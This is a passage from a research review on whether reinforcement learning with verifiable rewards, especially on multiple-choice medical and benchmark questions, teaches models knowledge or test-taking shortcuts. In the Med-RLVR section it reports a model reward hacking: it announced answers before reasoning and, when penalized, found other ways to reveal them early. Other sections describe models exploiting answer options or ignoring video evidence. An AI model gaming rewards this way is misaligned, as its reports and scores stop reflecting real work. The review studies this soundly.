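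The most useful training questions were those that the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. During training, the model occasionally answered one of them correctly, and GRPO reinforced that answer.

This mechanism may work much less well with multiple-choice items. A correct answer to an obscure open-ended question probably comes from recall, so even a rare success is informative. If the question instead has four options, and the model recalls the fact once in 128 attempts and guesses the rest, it will earn one reward for recall and about 32 for lucky guesses. GRPO can still favor recall in the long run, because recall succeeds every time, but the lucky guesses obscure that signal, which also has to compete with any cue in the options.

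*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports smaller gains from training a 20-billion-parameter model on trivia questions and letting it reason before answering. The model's recall rose from 60% to 70% on new trivia questions and from 31% to 35% on Natural Questions. Its rise on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, could be due to chance.

Their results also show that answer format can easily exaggerate such gains. When the researchers counted only answers that exactly matched the reference wording, accuracy on the trivia test rose by 27 percentage points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. When they counted any response that contained the correct answer, it rose by 10 points. Much of the larger gain therefore came from better formatting, which is unsurprising because an exact match earned twice as much reward as an answer with extra words.

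Ma and Hewitt found no consistent improvement in the reasoning itself. In many cases where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, the trained model simply reached the correct answer sooner. They suggest that the best reasoning for recall is whatever helps the model recall the fact, even if it isn't logical. If so, it will be hard to tell from a model's written reasoning whether training improved its recall or taught it to guess well.

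*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* describes a stricter attempt to separate recall from the supply of new information. The researchers used a large text collection to estimate which facts a model was likely to have seen before. They trained the model on rare facts it couldn't recall, then tested it on common facts that it also couldn't recall and that involved different kinds of relationship. Accuracy on the common facts rose from zero to 10.1% in a smaller model and 7.1% in a larger one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on supplied answers, achieved less than 1% with the same questions.

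The starting point of zero slightly exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers selected facts that the model had missed three times. The model might have recalled some of them on a fourth attempt without any training. But the supervised models took the same test and recalled almost nothing, so retesting probably explains little of the gain. After training, the model still missed about nine in ten of the facts.

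The source of the training responses also mattered. In the smaller model, GRPO reached 10.1% when the model wrote fresh responses before each update, but only 3.4% when it reused responses from before training. Repeatedly training the model on its own latest correct answers worked almost as well as GRPO with fresh responses, at 9.6%. The improvement seems to come from practice at searching for an answer. Practice on items with options might also make a model better at searching the options for clues, but these experiments could not test this because the training questions had no options.

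### Does training extend a model or sharpen it?

Researchers also debate the wider question of whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they can already do. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An increase at k = 1 shows better reliability, while an increase at k = 256 suggests the model can solve problems that were previously out of reach.

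Many studies have found that RLVR improves pass@1 while pass@256 stagnates or falls. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which GRPO training made 5.4% of problems newly solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve another 6.3%. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model concentrates on fewer ways of answering.

Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove the model has learned nothing new. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already nearly 100%, so further training on it can't raise that figure but can still make the model's answers less varied. When they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. After ordinary training, the model could also solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times,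 but it failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that it had solved before.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different stages. When they applied it directly to the base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics problems. Sharpening appeared only when supervised fine-tuning came first. Reinforcement learning also left scores on six tests outside mathematics almost unchanged, so the model's gains did not amount to broader knowledge.

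Studies of how training changes the text of a response mostly suggest that the model learns to use its existing abilities better. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained model write solutions to competition problems. Wherever its top choice of token (a word or part of a word) differed from the trained model's, they substituted the trained model's choice. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90% of the improvement from training. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Making it favor its own most likely solutions did not help, so the trained model's choices contributed something. But once those few choices had redirected the untrained model, it could produce most of the solution itself.

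*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that training changes which answers the model gives but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. The study of factual recall discussed above found that the trained and untrained models represented statements of fact similarly but processed questions differently.

None of these results settles the debate for multiple-choice training, where pass@k is almost useless as a measure of ability. A model that guesses blindly among four options has a pass@16 of 99%. The paper that presents the theorem on sound reasoning raises a similar objection even in mathematics, because untrained models sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When an attempt counted only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct, the trained model beat the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

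## What happens to models trained on multiple-choice rewards?

In theory, rewarding a model for choosing the correct letter can teach it knowledge, test-taking cues or both. Several groups have trained models this way, mostly on medical exams. They generally report that scores rose, but few varied the options or hid part of the question to find out why.

### Med-RLVR

Zhang and colleagues tested whether medical reasoning would emerge from rewards alone. Their model, Med-RLVR, started as Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no training in following instructions, and they gave it no worked examples. They trained it ten times on each of the 10,178 training questions in MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions. The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) rather than the newer GRPO. In PPO, a second network learns to predict the reward, and training reinforces responses that earn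 more than predicted. The questions had at least five options, including "None of the above", so a blind guess had at most a one-in-five chance of being right.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. The two models did about equally well on new MedQA questions, but the reinforcement learning model, Med-RLVR, scored about 8 percentage points higher on MMLU-Pro's health questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the supervised model probably relied on "spurious correlations and shortcuts", while Med-RLVR learned reasoning that carries over to unfamiliar questions.

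The comparison doesn't establish this, because the supervised model had learned to give only a letter, whereas Med-RLVR wrote out its reasoning before answering. Some or all of the 8 points could come from reasoning during the test. A fairer comparison would use a supervised model that was also trained to write out its reasoning.

*MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of another model's written reasoning, using a larger model that handles images. After training on medical text questions, the reinforcement learning version averaged 54.9% on six image benchmarks and the imitation version averaged 43.8%. The untrained model had scored 53.5%, so the gap arose mostly because imitation lowered the score.

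The MMLU-Pro result makes memorized answers an unlikely source of Med-RLVR's advantage, since they wouldn't help on a different set of questions. But it can't rule out test-wiseness, because MMLU-Pro is also multiple choice and, as Chandak and colleagues showed, its options reveal some of the answers.

### Answering before reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also read the model's responses during training and describe six stages:

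1. The model ignored the required layout and wrote brief, unstructured answers.
2. It adopted the layout but became wordy.
3. It kept the layout and reasoned more concisely.
4. It announced the answer at the start of its reasoning and wrote much less.
5. It wrote step-by-step reasoning before the part of the response reserved for it, which made responses longer.
6. It put the reasoning back in the right place and kept it short, though it still took shortcuts on some questions.

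The researchers call the fourth stage reward hacking, meaning that the model collected the reward without doing what they intended. When they penalized early answers, the model found other ways to reveal the answer early. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved similarly. Deducting marks for wrong letters slightly lowered accuracy and made the habit more common. According to Zhang and colleagues, nobody had observed this behavior in mathematics or coding, perhaps because those tasks don't supply a short list of possible answers.

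A response that opens with "The correct answer is C" shows that the written reasoning came after the choice, but not how the model made the choice. One question from this stage is about treating itchy, watery eyes. The options are an ointment, warm compresses and three kinds of eye drops, including ketotifen, an antihistamine. A doctor who knows that ketotifen treats these symptoms might choose it without working through the alternatives. The model could have produced the same response by recalling that fact, or by guessing among the eye drops because they made up most of the options.

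Early answers are therefore evidence of skipped reasoning, but not of cue use. They could also result from better recall. After training on trivia questions without answer options, Ma and Hewitt's model often reached the correct answer sooner. To show that Med-RLVR used cues, researchers would have to remove a cue from a question and see whether the model's choice changed.

Longer reasoning isn't always sounder. Zhang and colleagues print two responses to a question about which drug to add to aspirin for a man with acute chest pain and asthma. The longer one, from the third stage, states that he needs clopidogrel and beta-blockers, then rejects propranolol, which is a beta-blocker, and dismisses the remaining drugs in almost identical sentences. The shorter one, from the sixth stage, states that he needs an antiplatelet drug and chooses clopidogrel. Neither mentions the asthma, which is a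 standard reason to avoid propranolol. Checking only the answer letter would catch neither the contradiction nor the omission.

### How the number of options affects training

Guo and colleagues ran more controlled experiments that changed only the options. They took 9,417 ten-option items from MMLU-Pro and set aside 1,413 for testing. By randomly removing distractors, they made versions of each item with two, four, six and eight options. They used GRPO to train separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version, and tested every copy on every version of the test items. They later repeated part of the experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

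| Model | Options in training | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No training | 81.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.8% | 67.9% |

Models generally did best when the test questions had about as many options as the training questions, and did worse as the difference grew. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to a particular number of choices.

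The results for Qwen2.5-14B are the most informative because they include a score from before training. Two-option training raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on the two-option test but by only 0.3 on the ten-option test. Both tests used the same questions and correct answers, so if the model had learned much more about the subjects, its score should have risen noticeably on both.

This is evidence that much of the gain was specific to the format, but the model may still have learned something about the subjects. A little extra knowledge can be enough to reject one random distractor but not nine. Letter preference may also be part of the explanation. In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J and sampled eight responses to each test item from the two smaller models. After two-option training, both models chose A and B too often.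 After ten-option training, their choices were close to even, and the untrained models fell in between. A preference for A and B lowers the score when the correct answer is further down the list, so it could hide a real improvement on the ten-option test.

The researchers also expanded the two-option training items back to ten options by having a model write eight new distractors for each. When Qwen2-7B wrote its own distractors, its accuracy on the ten-option test rose from 46.7% to 50.7%, about the same as after training on the original ten options. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 60% of the accuracy it had lost. Distractors from much stronger models worked no better overall, which suggests that the gain came mainly from matching the format rather than from knowledge in the stronger models' distractors.

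The number of answer options in training made little difference across the five test formats. Qwen2-7B averaged between 57.2% and 59.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B between 63.1% and 66.1%. Guo and colleagues conclude that others have overestimated the effect of lucky guesses on training.

### How often models earn spurious rewards

More options did make the reward more accurate. Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger language model, to judge whether each sampled response had the right answer and correct reasoning, and people checked these judgments. In 400 pairs of responses from the two smaller models, the spurious reward rate fell from 0.241 with two options to 0.095 with ten.

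The rate fell less than it would have if blind guessing were the only cause. If every spurious reward came from a blind guess, and reasoning was flawed equally often in both formats, five times as many options would have cut the rate to about 0.048, but the actual rate was twice that. Partial knowledge, cues or weak distractors could account for the difference.

The exact rates depend on what counts as flawed reasoning. For example, a response that states a correct fact in one sentence and then gives the answer could count as sound recall or as missing reasoning. Guo and colleagues also don't report how often the human checkers disagreed with DeepSeek-V3.1. The comparison between formats is more reliable than either rate alone, if the judge applied the same standard to both.

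A lower spurious reward rate didn't always lead to a better model. Qwen2-7B averaged 58.8% over the five test formats after ten-option training and 58.9% after two-option training, which fits the earlier argument that lucky guesses largely cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B did benefit from the lower rate, averaging 65.8% after ten-option training and 63.1% after two-option training.

### What weak distractors do

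Distractor quality mattered more for Qwen2-7B. To measure a distractor's strength, Guo and colleagues had a model answer each ten-option item eight times and calculated the share of wrong answers that chose that distractor. They then reduced each training item to the correct answer and one distractor, and tested the trained models on the ten-option items.

| Distractor kept in training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
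|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 39.87% | 49.36% |
| Chosen at random | 46.66% | 52.44% |
| Strongest for the model itself | 46.98% | 53.22% |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.41% | 51.13% |

With eight attempts and nine distractors, the model always left at least one distractor unchosen, so the "weakest" was one it had never picked. Training with these distractors instead of random ones lowered Qwen2-7B's score by almost 7 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's by about 3. The number of options was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the drop.

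Guo and colleagues also conclude that distractors chosen for their appeal to the model work best, but on much weaker evidence. The strongest distractors beat random ones by only 0.3 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in the other, and chance could easily produce such differences on a test of 1,413 items. The experiment shows that very weak distractors do harm, but not that the strongest are better than average ones.

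The harm has at least two explanations. With the weakest distractors, the models soon answered many training items correctly in all eight attempts, and their responses became shorter. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to skip detailed reasoning. A model that has learned to quickly reject one absurd option may also do badly with nine distractors that take more reasoning to rule out.

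The other explanation is that the models may have stopped learning, and so learned less than those trained on harder items, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all eight responses to an item are correct. The shorter responses favor the first explanation, since we wouldn't expect a model that had stopped learning to keep changing its style. But without scores for the untrained models on this test, we can't tell whether weak distractors made the models worse or only failed to improve them.

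Neither explanation involves a model that raises its test score by exploiting cues. Training with weak distractors led to lower scores on ordinary MMLU-Pro items than training with random distractors. Training on questions with easily eliminated options may therefore be more likely to be wasted than to inflate scores, at least when the test is harder than the practice questions.

### Gains on other medical tests

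In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained three models on ordinary four-option MedQA questions and tested them on MedQA and four other medical benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 47.2 → 49.3 | 59.1 → 62.1 | 69.8 → 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 44.4 → 46.2 | 58.6 → 57.5 | 63.9 → 64.8 |
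| SuperGPQA, clinical medicine | 25.6 → 25.5 | 33.3 → 33.6 | 37.2 → 38.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 10.2 → 11.0 | 14.3 → 16.3 | 14.4 → 16.4 |
| PubMedQA | 69.5 → 72.5 | 78.0 → 77.8 | 77.9 → 76.8 |

The models gained 2 to 3 percentage points on MedQA and an average of 0.3 to 1.4 points on the other tests. Students show a similar pattern when preparation helps them more on the test they practiced for. The models' gains may differ partly because MedQA covers different topics from the other tests. The number of answer options could also matter, since MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA offer up to ten.

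Even these modest gains are uncertain for the two smaller models. Guo and colleagues later report averages over three training runs, which they label as ordinary RLVR on the original questions. Across the five tests, Qwen2-7B averages 39.33% and Llama-3.1-8B averages 48.59%, compared with 39.39% and 48.63% before training. Either the gains vanished when the researchers repeated the training, or these figures are mislabeled and come from the untrained models.

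The gain was larger in law, where ordinary RLVR raised Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU-Pro score from 61.7% to 68.3%, averaged over three runs. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and the test had only about 100 questions. The improvement could reflect better legal reasoning or familiarity with how MMLU-Pro presents legal questions.

Other developers also report mixed results. AlphaMed's developers reported gains from medical multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues write that Nemotron-CrossThink, a project to extend RLVR beyond mathematics, found only modest gains from the format and attributed their modest size to the small number of possible answers. Neither result shows whether the models learned the subject.

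### Testing trained models without the question

A choices-only test offers more direct evidence. If training mainly teaches a model to exploit the options, its accuracy should also rise when it can't see the stem. In an appendix to their 2026 study of reasoning traces, Balepur and colleagues trained two copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach one copy to give the correct answer directly, and GRPO to reward the other for written reasoning that led to the correct answer. They then tested both copies on complete items and on the options alone.

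Both copies beat random guessing in both tests. The GRPO copy outscored the supervised one by more on complete items than on the options alone, where their scores were fairly close. Balepur and colleagues take this as further evidence that reasoning doesn't necessarily make models better at answering without the question.

The result is mildly reassuring about GRPO, but it compares one trained model with another rather than with the untrained model. Suppose both trained copies scored 45% from the options alone. Training would have taught them little about exploiting options if the untrained model already scored 44%, but a great deal if it scored 30%. Supervised training is not a neutral baseline, because Chandak and colleagues' classifier learned to exploit the options through that kind of training.

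The appendix also doesn't specify whether the models saw complete items during training. If both did, the choices-only test measures a side effect of normal training, which is what matters for RLVR. If the researchers instead trained separate copies on the options alone for that test, the result shows how much each method can extract from the options when there is nothing else to learn from. It would then be weak evidence of what a model learns when it can also see the question.

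### Models that answer without looking

With models that handle images or video, researchers can easily separate a question from the evidence needed to answer it. They can remove the image or video and leave the question and options, much as Tuinman and Katz removed the passage from reading tests. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested six multiple-choice video benchmarks this way and found accuracy well above chance on all six. They didn't train any models, but their results show that a model can earn rewards on video questions without access to the video.

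At least one trained model seems to have exploited this. *Video-R1* is a video model trained by reinforcement learning. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) examines its written reasoning and finds that it relied mainly on the text of the question and options, while the paper's own model, VidGround, consistently referred to the video. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the researchers selected and read the examples themselves, one of the two models was their own, and written reasoning may not show what a model actually used. The examples also don't show whether *Video-R1*'s reliance on text came from reinforcement learning or preceded it.

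In the MedVLThinker experiments, Huang and colleagues applied GRPO to two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model, using either 16,512 medical text questions or 115,456 questions about medical images. Before and after training, they tested the models on six benchmarks of questions about images.

| Training questions | 3B model, average accuracy | 7B model, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 53.5% |
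| Text only | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| With images | 52.3% | 53.7% |

Training on text-only questions helped more than training on questions with images, even though the tests were about images. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the image questions, which an older language model, GPT-3.5, had written from figures and captions in medical papers. The text questions came from real exams and other established collections. Training on them may have improved medical knowledge or reasoning that also helps with images. It may also have taught the models to handle answer options better, which would help on any multiple-choice test.

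The results on individual benchmarks look more like preparation for a particular test than the averages do. Training with images raised the 7B model's score by 6.1 percentage points on new questions from the same source, but lowered it by 8.3 on a pathology benchmark. The 3B model gained 9.4 points on the new questions and lost 10.4 on the pathology benchmark. The models must have learned something specific to the training source, whether its kinds of images, its topics or the way GPT-3.5 writes correct and incorrect options.

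The way Huang and colleagues chose training questions could also have made guessing more important. They had the 3B model answer every question 16 times and kept only those it got right between one and six times, to select items of medium difficulty. But a model that guesses blindly among four options will be right about four times in 16, so about 91% of the four-option items on which it guessed would pass the filter. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) addresses this problem by using repeated answers and the number of options to estimate whether a model can solve an item.

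Some evidence also favors multiple-choice rewards. *Asking like Socrates* (2025) trained a model on questions about satellite and aerial images. Rewriting the questions as multiple choice gave better results than rewarding free-form answers, and the reward rose steadily instead of fluctuating. This is probably because a program can check a letter more reliably than a phrase, which may be correct but worded differently from the reference answer. The comparison suggests that a slightly exploitable reward can be more useful than an unreliable one, but the higher scores don't measure how much the model used the options.

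### Training with the image removed

The most careful before-and-after experiment with missing evidence uses geometry problems that normally come with a diagram. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on these problems. They trained three copies with the real diagrams, three with a text description instead, three with a plain gray rectangle and three with no image. They then tested every copy on new problems, with and without the diagrams.

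| Seen during training | Accuracy with diagrams | Accuracy without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5% | 6.8% |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Text descriptions | 34.6% | 10.5% |
| No image | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| Gray rectangles | 30.0% | 10.0% |

Copies of the model trained without diagrams still achieved more than half of the full gain when tested with them. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray rectangles in place of diagrams produced 78% of the gain. The result was similar on the 497 problems for which the untrained model had already given an answer that the scoring program could read, so the copies hadn't just learned to write answers in the right place.

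Accuracy without diagrams stayed around 10–11% even after training, which suggests that the models weren't choosing from a short list of options. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test multiple-choice cues, but it affects how we should interpret a test that does. The copy trained on real diagrams gained 23.8 percentage points when tested with diagrams and only 3.6 without them, but copies trained without images achieved much of the same gain. The larger gain with diagrams isn't enough to show that training taught the model to read them.

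If a model's accuracy on a choices-only test stays flat during training, the model hasn't become better at answering without the question stem. But its improvement on complete items could still come from something other than subject knowledge, such as combining hints in the stem and the options more effectively. Training another copy of the model with the stems hidden, then testing it on complete items, would help show how much of the gain depended on reading the questions.

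Ye and colleagues also tested which visual skills had improved. They paired images that had the same question but different answers, and gave credit only if the model got both right, so a model that ignored the image would score zero. After training on real diagrams, the small model was 14.3 percentage points better at reading a value when an arrow marked the spot. Training with gray rectangles produced almost the same improvement, 13.8 points. Neither kind of training made it noticeably better at finding a named point on a plot and reading its coordinates.

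Longer training made the model worse at finding named points, a skill the geometry benchmark might seem to measure. In two 400-step runs that also trained the part of the model that processes images, accuracy at this task fell from 45.5% to about 41%, while geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44–45%. In a shorter experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, however, training on real diagrams slightly improved the model's ability to find named points.

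### When the questions require looking

The same algorithm can teach the intended skill if the model can't earn the reward any other way. Ye and colleagues generated plots with eight or twelve labeled points and asked for details such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They also made a second version of each plot, often with a different answer to the same question. Without the image, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly only about 0.3% of the time.

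The researchers trained the model with standard GRPO, giving half the reward for a correct answer and half for correct formatting. On new plots with 20 points, more than it had seen in training, its accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Copies trained for 30 steps on gray rectangles instead of plots showed essentially no improvement, even when the test included the plots. The model trained on plots also improved at finding named points, a task that was not part of its training.

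These results favor real learning over test-taking skill or a format gain, because the copies trained on gray rectangles could have learned the layout just as well. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports a compatible result on questions it classes as "Vision-Grounded", where GRPO raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 21.5% to 39.3%. The model wrote its own answers, so it had no options to exploit. But the test had only 100 items, and the scores alone don't show whether the model needed the training images to improve.

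In the final comparison, Ye and colleagues kept the plots, the reward and the amount of training the same, but added a caption that gave away the answer to each training question, so the model no longer needed the plots to earn the reward. The improvement in finding the right point fell by nearly two-thirds.

This is close to what critics of multiple-choice rewards fear, since an easy way to get the answer displaced much of the learning. But the caption gave the answer every time, whereas a long correct option or a weak distractor helps on only some items. It is still unclear how much learning a less reliable cue would displace. That probably depends on how often the cue works and how hard the subject is for the model.

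## Do higher scores survive a change of question or answer format?

A model that has learned a subject should keep most of its score gain when the same questions appear in another form. Researchers have tested this by hiding the options, replacing the correct option, and rescoring the same responses with a different program. In several small models, rescoring removed most of a reported gain.

### Hiding the options

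Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown made the broadest comparison for *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. They tested 27 language models on 15 benchmarks. Eleven were reasoning models, which always write out their reasoning before answering. The strongest was OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. The researchers presented questions in five ways:

1. The model saw only the options.
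2. It saw the question and the options, then reasoned and chose.
3. It saw only the question and wrote its own answer.
4. It reasoned about the question first, and saw the options afterwards.
5. It saw a version in which "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options.

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, so the researchers removed questions whose stems referred to the options ("Which of the following") or broke off mid-sentence. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. For the comparison with free answers, they also needed answers that a simple program could check, which favored numbers and formulas. The results therefore apply more to calculation than to recalling facts such as a drug's side effects.

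Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason over the options than when they had to write their own answers. Blind guessing can't explain a gap that large, because on four-option questions it adds at most 25 points, and only for a model that can't answer any of them.

Under the correction for guessing described earlier, a model that answers 50% of questions correctly without options should score 62.5% with four options. If it scores 85%, the paper counts the extra 22.5 points as "exploitation".

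That word covers partial knowledge as well as tricks. The correction assumes that a model guesses blindly whenever it can't produce the answer, but the model may know enough to reject some distractors. If the model in this example could always reject two of the three distractors, it would reach 75%, and partial knowledge would explain 12.5 of the 22.5 points.

### Reasoning before the options appear

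In the fourth presentation, the model works out an answer from the question alone, then sees the options and must reply with a single letter. This comes closer to isolating what the options contribute, because the model can match its answer to an option but can't reason backwards from the options. Here, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well models answered without options.

Some models scored higher when they saw the options from the start than when they saw them only after answering freely. This was true even though Raman and colleagues counted a question in the delayed condition as correct if either the free answer or the later letter was right. The three largest models without built-in reasoning showed this gap, and the Qwen3 reasoning models showed a wider one. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between models because only the timing of the options changes.

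The researchers could include Qwen3 because its reasoning can be switched off for the second step. Most reasoning models can't answer with a single letter, so they got another chance to reason once the options appeared. Allowing only one letter also causes errors, and the paper reports that the share of correct free-form answers followed by a wrong letter ranged from under 1% for Llama-3-8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Without the more generous scoring, some of the apparent benefit of seeing the options early would have come from models failing to choose the letter that matched their correct answer.

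### When the options help fairly

Options can help a model that understands the problem. A physics question may not specify how precise the answer should be, but a list of options shows this. In this study, the grading program rounded the correct number to as many decimal places as the model gave, so a model that reported too many digits and got the last one wrong received no credit, though it could easily have picked the right option. Options can also show which meaning of an ambiguous question the writer intended.

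Answer options can also lead a model to the correct choice after a wrong calculation. A model that calculates 4.7 when the answer is 5 may choose 5 as the nearest option. Raman and colleagues measured how often models reached the correct option this way after giving a wrong free-response answer, and found 18% for Qwen2.5-14B, 21% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 86% for Gemma-3-12B. Much of Gemma's benefit from the options may therefore have come from getting credit despite small errors.

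Checking an option can also be easier than finding the answer. Someone who can't solve x³ − 4x = 15 can try the options 1, 2, 3 and 4, and find that 3 works. This takes some algebra, but not the ability to solve the equation. Whether it deserves credit depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer choosing among four standard parts does something similar, but most users don't give a model a list of answers. The paper cites a study of ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

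According to the ICML 2026 summary of *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model chooses is also often misleading about the mistake it made. A developer who uses those choices to find out what a model misunderstands may correct the wrong thing.

A more recent experiment makes elimination less effective without hiding the correct answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives models several related questions with one shared pool of options, so ruling out a few bad distractors no longer leaves only the correct answer. On a reading benchmark, the six models that had scored above 80% lost at most 14 percentage points, while the five that had scored below 77% lost 15 to 24. On MMLU-Pro, the strongest model lost only 1 point. The paper concludes that strong models mostly recognize their answers and that weaker ones had gained points by elimination.

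Models lost accuracy only when the larger pool contained plausible wrong answers. When the researchers replaced those with correct answers to unrelated groups of questions, every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary test.

This may be consistent with the finding that large models gain most from options, because a shared pool still contains the correct answer. A strong model may recognize an answer that it couldn't have produced, so its gain may depend on the correct answer being listed but not on the distractors being weak.

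### Replacing the key

In a NOTA item, "none of the others is correct" replaces one of the options. If it replaces the correct answer, a model that usually picks the most plausible option will choose a distractor, while a model that has learned the answer should detect that the answer is missing.

Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" (NOTA) in one of every *k* questions, where *k* is the number of options, and replaced a wrong answer with it in the rest. Most reasoning models scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when they reasoned first and were then shown these options. When NOTA was correct, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model chose it 58% of the time, Llama-3-70B 46% and Mistral-7B 32%. DeepSeek chose NOTA sparingly, and 85% of those choices were correct.

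Replacing the correct option in every question lowers scores more. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) did this with 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private set of Spanish university entrance exams. On average, models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the Spanish exams. The table gives MMLU results for six of the models.

| Model | Original questions | Key replaced |
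|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence of memorization. A model that has stored a link between a question and its answer can't use that link once the answer is removed. The larger drop on MMLU, which is public, fits this explanation.

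Their comparison of languages does not support memorization. Memorization should cause larger drops in the language in which a question first appeared, and they report this pattern. But their own averages show slightly larger drops in the translated versions, by 1.6 percentage points for MMLU and 0.4 for the Spanish exams. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), a later summary of the research, describes the differences between languages as minimal.

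*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaced a random option instead, so the correct answer usually remained. Accuracy still fell by about 12 percentage points across 18 open models. Replacing a wrong option should rarely make a question harder, so most of the loss probably came from the minority of questions that lost their correct answer. If all of the loss came from those questions, and every question had four options, accuracy on them would have fallen by almost 50 points.

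### Why a failed NOTA item is ambiguous

A model might fail because it had been relying on elimination or on a vague sense of which option fits best. It might also have learned to avoid NOTA. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that exam writers often include it but seldom make it the correct answer. GPT-3.5's score of 9% supports this explanation, because a model with no knowledge and no preference among the options would score about 25% on four-option items.

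The wording of an answer option can also change a model's score. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered five-option arithmetic problems in which the last option was always correct. It scored 17% when that option was "Something else" and 32% when it was "None of the above", although the two phrases mean the same thing here and the arithmetic was unchanged. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

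*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised accuracy on "none of the above" questions to 57.7%, still well below accuracy on standard questions. If models had failed only because the format was unfamiliar, fine-tuning should have closed more of the gap, though one round may not have been enough to undo a habit formed over much longer training.

Models trained to be helpful may know that an option is wrong and still choose it to comply with the request. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues asked models arithmetic, specialist and medical questions in which every option was wrong. The helpful models often chose one anyway. Base models, without that training, were more willing to reject every option, and larger base models were better at it.

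The altered item can also be faulty. Medical exams often ask for the best treatment, not the only acceptable one. If "none of the others" replaces the best treatment, the second best becomes a reasonable answer and "none of the others" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the questions in MMLU and MMLU-Pro ask for the best answer, and they left those questions unchanged. Sánchez Salido and colleagues excluded questions that already had options such as "all of the above", but that filter wouldn't catch most best-answer questions, so some of the errors they counted may have been reasonable answers.

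Passing a NOTA item doesn't prove knowledge either. Replacing the key with NOTA is meant to expose answering by elimination, but elimination still works when the distractors are weak. If NOTA replaced the key in the earlier warfarin item, the remaining options would say that spinach contains caffeine, dissolves the tablet or causes fever. Someone who has never heard of vitamin K can reject all three and choose NOTA.

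### What the comparisons say about reinforcement learning

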